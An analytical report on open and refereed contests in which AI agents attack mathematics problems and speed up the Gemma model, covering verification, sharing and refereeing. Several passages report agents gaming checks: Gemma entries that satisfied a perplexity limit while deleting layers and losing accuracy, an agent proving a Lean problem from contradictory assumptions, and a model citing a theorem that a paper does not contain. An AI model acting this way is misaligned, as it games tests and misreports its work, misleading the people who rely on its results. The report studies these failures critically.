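The directed agents reused KawaiiCorgi's methods and reached 600 balls "with relative ease". According to Bianchi and colleagues, the rounding mattered more than the new formula. An agent then compared the arrangements of 594 to 600 balls to find out why progress had stopped, and found that they all shared 496 centres.

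Each centre in this common core is a list of eleven coordinates. Sixteen of the centres have a single 2 or −2 in one of the first eight positions and zeros elsewhere. The other 480 have 1 or −1 in four positions and zeros elsewhere, with 30 permitted choices of the four positions and 16 combinations of signs for each choice. All these centres lie at the required distance of 2 from the middle, because 2² and 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² both equal 4.

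To get past 600, the agent gave up on having only whole numbers. It kept the core and added 108 centres that use three new directions in the last three coordinates:

u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3.

These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, like the edges of a tilted box. The first eight coordinates fall into four fixed pairs. For 96 of the new centres, the agent put 1 or −1 in each position of one pair and added √2 times one of the tilted directions, with either sign. Four pairs, three directions and eight combinations of signs give 96. The other 12 centres are nonzero only in the last three coordinates, and each combines two of the tilted directions.

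The tilt is what makes the new balls fit. Some centres in the core have a 1 in one of the last three positions and share at most one position with any pair. The product of such a centre with one of the 96 new ones is at most

1 + √2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.943,

which is below the limit of 2, so the balls don't overlap. If the three directions had run along the coordinate axes, the product could have reached 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the balls would have overlapped. The √2 also explains why rounding everything to whole numbers could not have produced this arrangement.

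### Gradual progress on the second autocorrelation inequality

The kissing number record depended on one new arrangement and a final step that made it exact. Agents improved another record, for the second autocorrelation inequality, by repeatedly refining a single family of solutions.

Suppose that two people each draw a number from the same probability distribution f and add their numbers together. The distribution of the sum is the autoconvolution of f, written f ⋆ f. With two dice, for example, 7 is the most common total and 2 and 12 are the rarest, so the distribution of the sum has a peak even though each die is flat. The problem asks how close the distribution of the sum can come to a flat block. Its score is

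∫(f ⋆ f)² / (∫(f ⋆ f) × max(f ⋆ f)).

If the distribution of the sum were perfectly flat, the score would be 1. If f is flat, the sum has a triangular distribution and the score is 2/3. Stranger shapes of f score higher, and each of their scores is a lower bound on the best possible score.

A computer represents f as a row of steps and adjusts their heights. The earlier solutions from AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a model on the problem it is trying to solve, used 50,000 steps. A Together AI agent doubled the number to 100,000. Splitting each step into two of equal height doesn't change the function or its score, but it gives the agent twice as many heights to adjust. Four other agents then improved this version, and the best of them, JSAgent, reached 0.962214. Finally, ClaudeExplorer used 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643. The organisers give the previous record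 as 0.9610, so the total gain was less than 0.002.

Many agents used Dinkelbach's method, which avoids maximising a ratio directly. Let N be the ratio's numerator, D its denominator, and λ the best score so far. The agent looks for a function that makes N − λD greater than zero. Any such function has a ratio above λ, so the agent can raise λ to the new ratio and repeat the search. Agents discussed this method on the board and combined it with others, including simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck.

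By mid-April, 17 agents had submitted 18 solutions to this problem. Together AI wrote that a student had worked with Claude on ClaudeExplorer's solution, offering suggestions while Claude wrote the code. Epoch would probably now class this result as "human + AI". JSAgent took the lead from ClaudeExplorer before Together AI had finished writing its announcement, but ClaudeExplorer had regained it by May.

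Sharing saved work here, since most steps started from another agent's solution, but it may not have been necessary. An agent with a large enough budget could have doubled the number of steps by itself, and Dinkelbach's method had been known since 1967.

### Which results count as records

In May 2026, Bianchi and colleagues listed 15 active problems and reported new records on 11 of them. The previous best scores came from AlphaEvolve, except those for the Erdős problem and the first autocorrelation inequality, which came from TTT-Discover.

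| Problem | Better score | Previous best | EinsteinArena, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 604 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380876 | 0.380871 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.4556 | 1.4523 |
| Flat polynomials, degree 69 | Lower | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
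| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.889266 | 12.889230 |
| Prime number theorem | Higher | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |
| Tammes problem, 50 points | Higher | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 |
| Edges and triangles in a graph | Higher | −0.71249 | −0.71171 |

Nobody had beaten the previous best result on the other four problems: packing 26 circles into a square, difference bases, placing 11 points in a triangle, and placing 282 charges on a sphere.

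The records differ greatly in importance. In the Tammes problem, where the goal is to place 50 points on a sphere as far apart as possible, the gain is two units in the seventh decimal place. An improvement that small may come from calculating a known arrangement more precisely, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the agents found a new one. An improved kissing arrangement, by contrast, must have at least one more ball.

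In the prime number theorem problem, the score is a lower bound on the ratio of the number of primes up to x to x/log x as x grows. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that this ratio tends to exactly 1, so a score of 0.99490 adds nothing to what they know about primes. The score is a record for one kind of elementary argument, using at most 2,000 terms. The previous best, 0.92129, is the value that Pafnuty Chebyshev obtained in the 1850s with a formula of five terms. Bianchi and colleagues say that people already had substantially better solutions to this problem than AI systems did, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that all 11 results beat every earlier human or AI solution.

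The verifier for this problem is also weaker than the one for kissing arrangements. The argument requires a condition to hold for every x from 1 upwards, but the verifier tests only ten million random values, none more than ten times the largest number in the submission. A high score is therefore good numerical evidence, but establishing a mathematical bound requires a separate proof.

The table and the April announcement each list 11 records, but only nine appear in both, so together they name 13 different problems. Only the announcement lists a packing of 12 hexagons and a problem about 14 points in a convex region. Only the table lists the Erdős problem and the second autocorrelation inequality, although the announcement's main text describes new best results on both.

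At least one of the records has already been beaten. Bianchi and colleagues note that SimpleTES, another AI system for scientific discovery, reached 0.380868 on the Erdős problem after EinsteinArena had reached 0.380871. Other mathematicians have accepted the kissing result. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) cites it as an example of the growing role of machines in discrete geometry, and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (September 2026) gives 604 as the latest figure for eleven dimensions. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (September 2026) reports that The Station, a separate multi-agent project, has also produced exact arrangements of 604 balls. That paper also announces new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions, so any figure from the spring may since have been beaten.

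### Testing the claim that sharing caused the gains

In his talk, Zou said that collaboration was critical to the kissing result and that no single agent or model could solve the problem alone. He gave no data on agents that had tried, and Bianchi and colleagues did not run a comparison group in which agents could not see each other's solutions. Their evidence is the sequence of submissions, in which agents repeatedly built on each other's work. They reconstructed much of this sequence by measuring how closely each submission resembled earlier ones.

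The sequence shows that agents reused solutions. KawaiiCorgi started from the arrangement that alpha_omega_agents had published, which almost certainly saved time. But alpha_omega_agents was still refining its arrangement when KawaiiCorgi finished, and might have reached zero itself a week later. The announcement also describes the final rounding as the joint work of several agents, whereas Bianchi and colleagues attribute it to KawaiiCorgi alone.

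Sharing may also have delayed the result. Before 8 April, several agents kept refining the arrangement with a penalty of 0.156, which was a dead end. Similarly, programmers in the TopCoder experiment who could see each other's code tried fewer approaches. One agent broke the stalemate by submitting something unlike the leading solution, though its owner's agents may have learned from the others' failures on the discussion board.

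The Erdős problem gives the clearest reason to doubt that sharing everything is enough to produce a better solution. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 different constructions and opened 37 discussion threads on it, but none had beaten the solution that Together AI's own agents had found. The participants had the same public verifier, leaderboard and discussion boards as on the kissing problem.

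Bianchi and colleagues also analysed the discussions by having a language model, GPT-5.5, propose categories for the posts and then sorting the posts by keywords. On the kissing problem, 34% of the posts dealt mainly with the hidden structure of an arrangement, such as symmetry or coordinates close to whole numbers. Observations of this kind led to the exact solution. Keywords can show what agents wrote about, but not whether another agent read a post and changed its plans as a result.

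Beating AlphaEvolve doesn't settle the question, because the two efforts differed in much more than sharing. The agents of April 2026 ran on models up to a year newer, their owners could help them, and they started with AlphaEvolve's result as a target. The old record may also have been easier to beat than its history suggests. Before EinsteinArena opened, Ganzhinov, who set the record of 592, considered the bound in eleven dimensions weak and expected it to rise well above 600, according to *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

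The organisers could test the claim directly by giving two groups of the same agents equal budgets, then showing one group every submission and discussion and the other only its own scores. They would need to repeat this on several problems, since a single lucky arrangement can decide the result on any one of them. They would also have to record the failed attempts that EinsteinArena discards.

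## Open contests on model speed and formal proof

On the kissing problem, an agent could pass the exact test only by solving the problem. Two other open contests in 2026 lacked such a test. In one, agents sped up a language model, but the fastest version had become much worse at answering questions. In the other, agents proved thousands of formal statements, some of which did not match the problems they were meant to represent.

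### The Gemma challenge

In June 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Google's Gemma team invited anyone to use an agent to speed up Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model that people can download and run. Over six days, more than 100 agents exchanged over 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions. The model initially ran at about 100 tokens per second, and the fastest entries reached nearly five times that.

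The organisers kept the contest's files in online folders called buckets. Anyone who can write to a bucket can also delete other people's work in it or rewrite the instructions, so the organisers gave each agent a private bucket and put the central one behind a server that accepted only certain kinds of change. To publish a result, an agent asked the server to copy it to the central bucket. That bucket held the instructions, messages, leaderboard and shared files, and came to only 97 MB. Some private buckets grew to 100 GB, so the agents couldn't see most of what the others tried.

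Agents used the message board to announce plans, form task forces and argue about results, and their owners could post there too. Submissions carried tags that made their lineage easy to follow.

The rules in *Efficient Gemma Challenge* required every entry to run on an Nvidia A10G graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Agents could change the software that runs the model and the precision of its stored numbers, but they could not swap in another model or switch off its ability to handle images and sound. The score was the number of tokens generated per second, and the organisers checked it by rerunning entries on prompts the agents had never seen.

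chiku-inu, a competitor who published detailed notes afterwards, reports that a claimed speed had to hold up to within 5% in this second run. That mattered because even identical software ran at different speeds on different occasions, by as much as 5 tokens per second. Anyone who ran the same entry many times and submitted the best result would get a flattering number. One entry claimed 509 tokens per second and managed 469 when the organisers ran it. The same variation makes the top of the leaderboard hard to interpret, since three of the leading entries scored 489.61, 489.63 and 489.66.

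### A limit on perplexity

The easiest way to speed up a model is to damage it, for example by deleting parts of it. To prevent this, the organisers set a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. Suppose that the text has N tokens, and that the model, having seen everything before the i-th token, gives that token a probability of pᵢ. The perplexity is then

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

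A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1, and one that gave every token a probability of one half would score 2. The text came from a larger Gemma model. The limit was about 2.42, 5% above the reference score, so the reference was about 2.30. The limit allowed the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token to drop from about 43% to 41%.

The perplexity test is less strict than it sounds, because perplexity averages over every token and most tokens in an answer are routine. In a worked solution of 500 tokens, a single token might state the final answer. If a damaged model gives that token a probability of 1% where the original gave it 90%, the sum in the formula changes by ln 90, or about 4.5. Spread over 500 tokens, this raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The model could fail on five such tokens in every solution and still pass. The test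 also gives the model the correct text before each token, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it would when writing an answer.

Another rule required each entry to produce the same output as a plain, slow run of the checkpoint the agent had submitted. A checkpoint is a file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This stopped agents from gaining speed through careless text generation. But the rule compared the entry with the agent's own checkpoint, which could already differ a good deal from Google's.

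### The fastest entry and the fastest that kept quality

The fastest entry in the organisers' account generated 491.8 tokens per second, and 487.6 on the private prompts. The private prompts confirmed its speed but did not reveal that its answers had become less accurate. Late in the contest, the organisers gave the top entries two question-answering tests. This entry scored 15 points lower than the original model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 40 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

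Much of that speed came from making the model smaller. The graphics card has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly to generate text, and chiku-inu found that this took up most of the time. Agents could therefore speed up the model almost in proportion to the weights they removed. The fastest entry deleted whole layers, the blocks of calculation that a model applies one after another. It also shortened the vocabulary, the list of tokens that the model can write. A shorter vocabulary need not raise the perplexity much if it covers the tokens in the test text.

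chiku-inu had published a checkpoint with 5 of Gemma's 42 layers missing. Removing one of the early layers actually improved the perplexity, while removing a sixth layer broke the limit, so the agent stopped at five. In other words, the perplexity limit determined how much of the model to delete, and nobody had yet tested how well the remainder answered questions. Other agents then built on this checkpoint, and by chiku-inu's account all the verified entries at 488 to 489 tokens per second used it. When agents share a component, they share its faults as well. These entries may have lost quality in much the same way as the fastest one, although the organisers published test results in their account only for the fastest entry and its undamaged rival.

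That rival reached 315 tokens per second, with scores on both tests comparable to those of the original Gemma. It used a better version of speculative decoding, which many of the entries used in some form. In this entry, a small model called the drafter guesses the next seven tokens. Gemma then checks them all in a single pass and keeps those before the first mistake, so the drafter affects the speed of the output but not its content. Checking seven guesses takes little longer than writing one token because Gemma reads its weights only once per pass.

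Before each round of guesses, the drafter ran a warm-up calculation over many positions in the text. A group of agents realised that this drafter treats each position independently and reuses information Gemma has already stored. It therefore needed to run the calculation only for the position where the guessing starts. The agents made that calculation an ordinary step of the seven-step loop. They then recorded the whole loop as one graph, a list of operations that the card can replay after a single command, so the card no longer had to wait for separate instructions.

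The fastest entry also used a drafter, which its makers had trained on the kinds of mathematics and science prompts that appeared in the speed test. This doesn't harm the answers, but the model would probably run more slowly on other kinds of text, where more of the drafter's predictions are wrong.

The contest therefore sped up Gemma about threefold without a clear loss of quality, and nearly fivefold if the losses don't matter to the user. Competitors still used "quality" to mean only that a model met the perplexity limit. In August, VIDRAFT's *The Fast Gemma Challenge* (2026) claimed a verified speed of 510.58 tokens per second, "reached without sacrificing quality". The entry used chiku-inu's checkpoint, with five layers removed and a vocabulary of about 12,000 tokens. VIDRAFT's only evidence of quality was a perplexity of 2.393.

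The speed is also hard to reconcile with the other accounts. The organisers' highest figure is 491.8, and chiku-inu argued that a verified 500 was nearly impossible. The best entries ran at about 470 on the private prompts, so a claimed speed within 5% of that could be at most about 495.

### Agents that asked for a stricter test

Some agents found ways to keep the perplexity under the limit no matter how their changes affected the model. Others objected on the message board that this defeated the purpose of the contest. They called for a stricter test and restricted their own entries to changes that would not harm the model. The organisers then added the two question-answering tests.

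This is an encouraging example of agents policing each other, but nobody can tell how much of it was the agents' own idea. Their owners could instruct them privately, and most agents shared only summaries of their work, not full logs. The organisers want complete logs in future contests, partly to see how much influence the owners have.

The contest's dashboard, *Speed is Efficiency*, also gave the agents two conflicting instructions. The first was to make the model fast "without degrading quality". The second was the scoring rule, which defined the score as tokens per second, with perplexity as the only stated condition. The agents that objected were following the first instruction, while those that cut out layers were following the second. It is unknown whether this split came from differences between the models, their prompts or their owners.

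### Why so many agents tried the same ideas

The organisers noticed that the agents soon settled on a few approaches. Few tried to devise their own way of storing weights at lower precision, write large new programs for the graphics card, or rework the software that runs the model. The organisers suggest that agents may lack research taste and willingness to explore. They also suspect that the message board contributed, because each new agent read about the existing approaches before adding more posts about them. chiku-inu noticed the same effect while competing and responded by measuring every remaining idea again.

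The agents in the Gemma challenge settled on the same few ideas, much as programmers in the TopCoder experiment tried fewer approaches when they could see each other's code. But every agent in the challenge could read the board, so there is no comparison group without access to it. Agents built on similar models might have settled on the same ideas even without the board.

The neglected ideas may also have been poor choices for a six-day contest. chiku-inu wrote a new program that let Gemma check several alternative continuations at once. It gave correct results but was about seven times slower per layer than the standard program it replaced, and the model generated only 115 tokens per second when the new program ran at every step. Storing the weights at even lower precision looked like the only realistic way to reach 500 tokens per second, but it needed a specialised program that would have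 taken days to write. With so little time, an agent could reasonably prefer to adjust something that already worked. A contest lasting several months would be a better test of whether agents avoid ambitious ideas.

### Left to Solve

On 26 November 2026, Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France, opened Left to Solve, a site where anyone's agent can work on open mathematics problems. He built it in three nights between classes, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*. An owner copies one line of text to an agent, which picks a problem, works on it on the owner's machine and submits a proof in Lean. According to the site's home page, "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts". The number of problems kept changing. One version of the home page listed 57,410, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean.

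The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *全球AI数学大会战*, counted 42 reported solutions on the first day and more than 2,400 by 29 November. Its figures call for some caution, because it also reports that 1,126 of 241 submitted proofs passed. Tom's Guide reported a total of 2,616 solutions on 30 November.

Lean can check a proof only after somebody has stated the problem in Lean. When the home page listed 57,410 problems, only about 3% of them had Lean statements, and whoever writes a new one may translate the problem wrongly.

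Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve* reports that most of the solved problems came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Tom's Guide says "many" did, and neither gives an exact share. The OEIS is a reference work on sequences of whole numbers, and its contributors often note patterns they have not proved. Some of these patterns are deep, but others remain open mainly because nobody has spent a few hours trying to prove them.

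One of the solved conjectures, attached to sequence A167481, dates from 2011. The conjecture is that a certain sum with alternating signs follows a recurrence, a rule for calculating each term from earlier ones. 新智元 reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved it in 37 lines of Lean. The 15 years it stayed open are weak evidence of its difficulty, because mathematicians have had algorithms for proving many recurrences of this general kind since the 1990s.

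OEIS conjectures were easier than open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for an agent that searched for Lean proofs of both. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that the agent proved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures, or about 9%. It settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

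By these standards, a total of 2,616 isn't implausible. It is about 6% of the 45,232 problems that Left to Solve listed on 2 December. But nobody has reported how many of those problems the agents seriously attempted, so their success rate is unknown.

Some problems on the site already had solutions. Erdős problem 999, also known as the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture, was open for decades until two mathematicians proved it in 2019. According to 新智元, an agent has now submitted a Lean proof. Such a proof would help people build on the theorem in Lean, but it would not solve an open problem.

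### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof fits the formal statement, and Erdős problem 123 shows how easily that statement can go wrong. The problem takes three whole numbers a, b and c, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, and considers all the products

aᵏ bˡ cᵐ, with k, l, m ≥ 0.

It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct products of this kind, none of which divides another. For example, if a, b and c are 2, 3 and 5, the products are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and so on. The number 7 is not among them, but it equals 2 + 5, and neither 2 nor 5 divides the other.

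The published question allows a, b and c to be any whole numbers from 1 upwards, so a literal translation into Lean would begin "for all a, b, c ≥ 1". An agent could then choose a = b = c = 1. No two of these numbers share a factor greater than 1, so they meet the condition. But every product equals 1, and since the products in a sum must be distinct, the only possible sum is 1. The number 2 therefore cannot be written in this way, and the formal statement is false.

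This disproof is valid and Lean would accept it, but it would be worthless because mathematicians understand that the question concerns numbers greater than 1. Colin Snyder, the developer of an AI system for open problems called Star Fleet Math, gives the intended version in Lean, with "1 < a", "1 < b" and "1 < c" as conditions. Erdős offered a prize for solving this version, which differs by only three symbols from the one a beginner could disprove.

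In this case, a faithful translation reproduced a mistake in the original wording. Lean's own conventions can also cause errors. Its natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 0. The statement that n − 1 is always less than n is true of ordinary numbers but false for Lean's natural numbers, because at n = 0 it claims that 0 is less than 0. Conjectures about sequences often involve subtractions and first terms, so translators have to watch for this constantly.

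A statement can also contain assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of whatever the statement claims. bigsnarfdude, a personal research blog, describes an experiment on a set of competition problems in which one agent found that a problem's assumptions contradicted each other and used the contradiction to prove it. Other agents had left notes about contradictory assumptions, so anyone who read them could see the fault.

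A translator can also write a formal statement about the wrong object. In August 2026, the OEIS contributor Antti Karttunen warned readers of the mailing-list discussion *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) to check announced results by hand. An agent had claimed to disprove a conjecture about sequence A379240 but had confused one sequence with another. If a Lean definition contained the same error, the proof could be valid and still concern the wrong sequence.

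### How many of the solutions are real

Even a few bad translations can invalidate a large share of the results, because a misstated problem is often much easier than the intended one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy, and that agents prove or disprove 45 of these. If the agents solve the other 950 at the 2.5% rate that Tsoukalas and colleagues found for Erdős problems, they add about 24 real solutions. Nearly two-thirds of the accepted proofs would then be for misstated problems, although only 5% of the statements were wrong. At the OEIS rate of 9%, there would be about 85 real solutions, and about a third of the accepted proofs would be for misstated problems.

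The harder the problems, the more suspicious one should be of an accepted proof. This is true even if the agents don't intend to cheat and simply try many problems and submit whatever Lean accepts.

Left to Solve does not treat Lean's acceptance of a proof as final, despite the promise on its home page. Tom's Guide reports that the site sorts its results into categories, including proofs awaiting review, results that were already known and solutions to incorrectly stated problems. The site's live activity page records cases in which an agent gave a valid proof of a faulty statement. Another page, called the Graveyard, lists attempts that the site has handed back and the reasons, so it preserves some of the kinds of failed attempt that EinsteinArena discards.

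The computer scientist Richard DeMillo objected in *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), published on his blog Number 10, that the press had repeated the figure of 2,616 solved problems while thousands of accepted proofs still needed review. He added that many of these proofs were already considered answers to the wrong question. Neither he nor Tom's Guide gave a number, so the share of real solutions could be anywhere from a small minority to a large majority.

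DeMillo's criticism applies better to the headline than to the site, because somebody had to review the proofs to find out which ones answered the wrong question. People have to do at least part of this review, and they cannot keep up with agents that produce hundreds of proofs a day. Organisers could reduce the work by testing each statement before they publish it. For instance, they could require a formal proof of a few easy facts that should hold if the translation is right, or let an agent spend ten minutes trying to break the statement with small numbers. Either test would probably have caught the literal version of problem 123.

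### Platforms that reported no solutions

Erdos Tasks, a much smaller platform, also invited agents to work on problems posed by Erdős. Its front page listed 52 open problems, 3 active agents, 26 proof attempts and no problems solved by AI. The latest activity was more than two months old.

The agents there mostly submitted calculations. One worked out the first four values of a sequence and used them to estimate where the sequence was heading. Another objected that four values were too few to support the estimate, and that a different attempt had tested only special cases and so proved nothing in general. These sensible criticisms show that agents can usefully review each other's work even when none of them solves the problem.

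It would be a mistake to conclude that Erdos Tasks had a worse design than Left to Solve. Suppose that each of its 26 attempts had a 2.5% chance of success, the rate that Tsoukalas and colleagues achieved with a few hundred dollars per problem. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be

0.975²⁶ ≈ 0.52.

So even with agents that strong, the platform had about an even chance of ending up with no successes. Several attempts were on the same problem, which makes that outcome even more likely. A platform that received thousands of attempts from the same agents would almost certainly have had some successes to announce.

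Another small project, *proving-ground leaderboard*, lists three Claude models under its open problems, with five verified reductions and no solutions between them. A reduction is a proof that an open problem would follow from another unproved statement. This is progress if the other statement is easier to prove, but a reduction can also replace a problem with one that is just as hard. The project therefore gives no partial score for open problems, on the grounds that agents could game it. Agents on Left to Solve can also use reductions to divide up hard problems, with one agent proving that a conjecture follows from several smaller claims and others working on those claims.

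Reporters in Britain, Russia, China and the United States covered Left to Solve within a week, but a platform that lists no solved problems gives them little to write about. People who follow these contests through the news will therefore hear mostly about the successful ones and overestimate how often a crowd of agents solves open problems.

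## Refereed contests with fixed rules

In a refereed contest, the organisers know before the start who has entered and which problems they will attempt, so the results include failures, which owners in an open contest can choose not to submit. Entrants can't copy each other before the deadline, and outside judges give the verdicts, so nobody has to rely on a developer's opinion of its own system. The First Proof project's first round, which ran without most of these rules, shows how much they matter.

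### First Proof's informal round

First Proof posed ten questions that had been solved but whose solutions were unpublished. The public had about a week to work on them before the organisers released the answers on 13 February 2026. Anyone could try any system, and *First Proof* set out no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company first believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and then six. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. When the organisers tested public models, the models produced a confidently worded proof for every question, but only two were correct.

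The two counts are weak evidence of which model was better. OpenAI's model worked alongside human experts, and the company based its count on specialists' feedback rather than a formal review. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check. Encrypting the answers had stopped people from looking them up, but the organisers often couldn't tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI. For the second round, they ran every system themselves.

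### Entry rules and problems in June

Abouzaid and colleagues announced the second round on 14 March and gave interested teams a month to get in touch. Each system had to take ten problems, solve them without further human input and record the tokens it used. It also had to perform about as well as the best public models did with a single prompt.

Only models that anyone could use by 28 May were eligible. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that a public service had to test models that the public could use. This rule kept out the unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* noted that Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, was also absent. The June scores therefore reflect the models a mathematician could buy at the time, which may have been well short of what the laboratories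 had.

The mathematicians who contributed problems had to supply a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. They promised not to discuss the problem with an AI system, except through a service that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies until the end of September. They also wrote down beforehand how new their argument was and how hard they thought the problem was.

The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper that nearly contained the answer. The models solved none of the remaining ten, so the test was somewhat harder than a random sample of such problems. It may also have been slightly unfair to Princeton's entry, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the trial. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro,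 which the other three entries relied on, was not in the trial because no service offered it without keeping data.

### How the referees decided

The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. At a meeting at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, the referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To decide between minor and major revisions, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the mistake without the referees seeing the correction.

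In First Proof, a correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how poor its writing or citations were, so a pass does not mean that a paper is fit to publish. Problem 2 concerned the shortest possible Möbius band, a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends joined. All three solutions that passed adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. The one from ETH Zurich followed his paper line by line in places and kept his labels, but never cited him. A journal would probably have rejected a human author for this.

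Referees also had to judge partial answers. In Problem 3, several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. With two equally weighted coins and p = 0.6, both must land heads for the total to reach 0.6. This happens only 36% of the time, so 0.6 fails.

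The mathematicians who set this problem had only a partial answer. They had proved that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works, by connecting the question to a well-known conjecture. The ETH system did not find that connection, but it ruled out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that p = 1/k works for every positive whole number k, and that p = 2/k works for k ≥ 6, which appears to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions. A checking program could not have compared the system's partial answer with the mathematicians'.

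A weakness of the procedure was that the editors who turned the referees' reports into final verdicts knew which system had written each solution, while the referees did not. First Proof had also accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it did not use them to pay the editors. It published all the reports, so anyone can check whether the verdicts follow from them.

### Four systems on ten problems

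| | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Momus (Princeton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Minor revisions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| Major revisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| No output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens written, millions | 18.9 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 |
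| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 (estimate) |

OpenAI's entry was the simplest, giving ChatGPT 5.5 Pro one prompt per problem at the highest reasoning setting. The universities all built harnesses. According to Nature, ProofCouncil used an "advisory council" of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to examine or improve ChatGPT's answers. UCLA's harness used only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. A technical fault corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to Gemini, so its low score can't be attributed entirely to the model or the design.

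UCLA and OpenAI passed the same five problems, though Nature placed UCLA second, ahead of OpenAI, and UCLA spent 41 times as much. The only evidence that a harness improves on its base model therefore comes from ProofCouncil, which passed two problems that ChatGPT failed. ProofCouncil produced nothing on a third problem, which ChatGPT solved, because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. A difference of one or two problems in ten could be luck.

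ProofCouncil's costs suggest that it gained its advantage by spending more on the harder problems. It spent only $215 in total on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, all of which ChatGPT passed with a single prompt. It spent 93% of its money on the other five problems it answered, and passed two of them. One was Problem 5, on an equation with a random term. All three referees called ProofCouncil's $313 proof, which took a different approach from the human one, essentially flawless. ProofCouncil spent the most, $951, on Problem 4, which no system came close to solving.

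The time mathematicians had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how hard it would be for the systems. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4's author had needed about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it.

On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was nearly the same as the statement it had been asked to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. OpenAI's prompt included an instruction not to stop until the proof was complete, which may have encouraged this. ProofCouncil made real progress on the same problem and stated clearly that it had not finished. Both were rejected, so systems got no credit in June for admitting that they were stuck.

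### Newer models and a penalty for wrong proofs

The third round, in October 2026, changed that by penalizing wrong proofs. *From Solvers to Research* explains that an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness, the same as a blank page. Referees scored writing and attribution separately from correctness. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, for example, a system should submit a proof only if it is more than 50% sure the proof is correct, whereas without the penalty it should submit everything.

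First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entrants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra again worked from a prompt. ProofCouncil returned with newer models, Anthropic entered a harness called Siege, and another team entered MerLean, which also ran on OpenAI's models. The fifth, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Siege left some problems blank, perhaps because of the penalty.

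First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and Astra seven for $36. At least one system solved each problem, whereas three problems had gone unsolved in June. According to the announcement, both systems solved two more problems than in June, which would put ProofCouncil's June score at seven, one more than in the published verdicts. The organisers may have counted the problem that ProofCouncil missed because of OpenAI's errors, since they thought it would probably have solved that problem otherwise.

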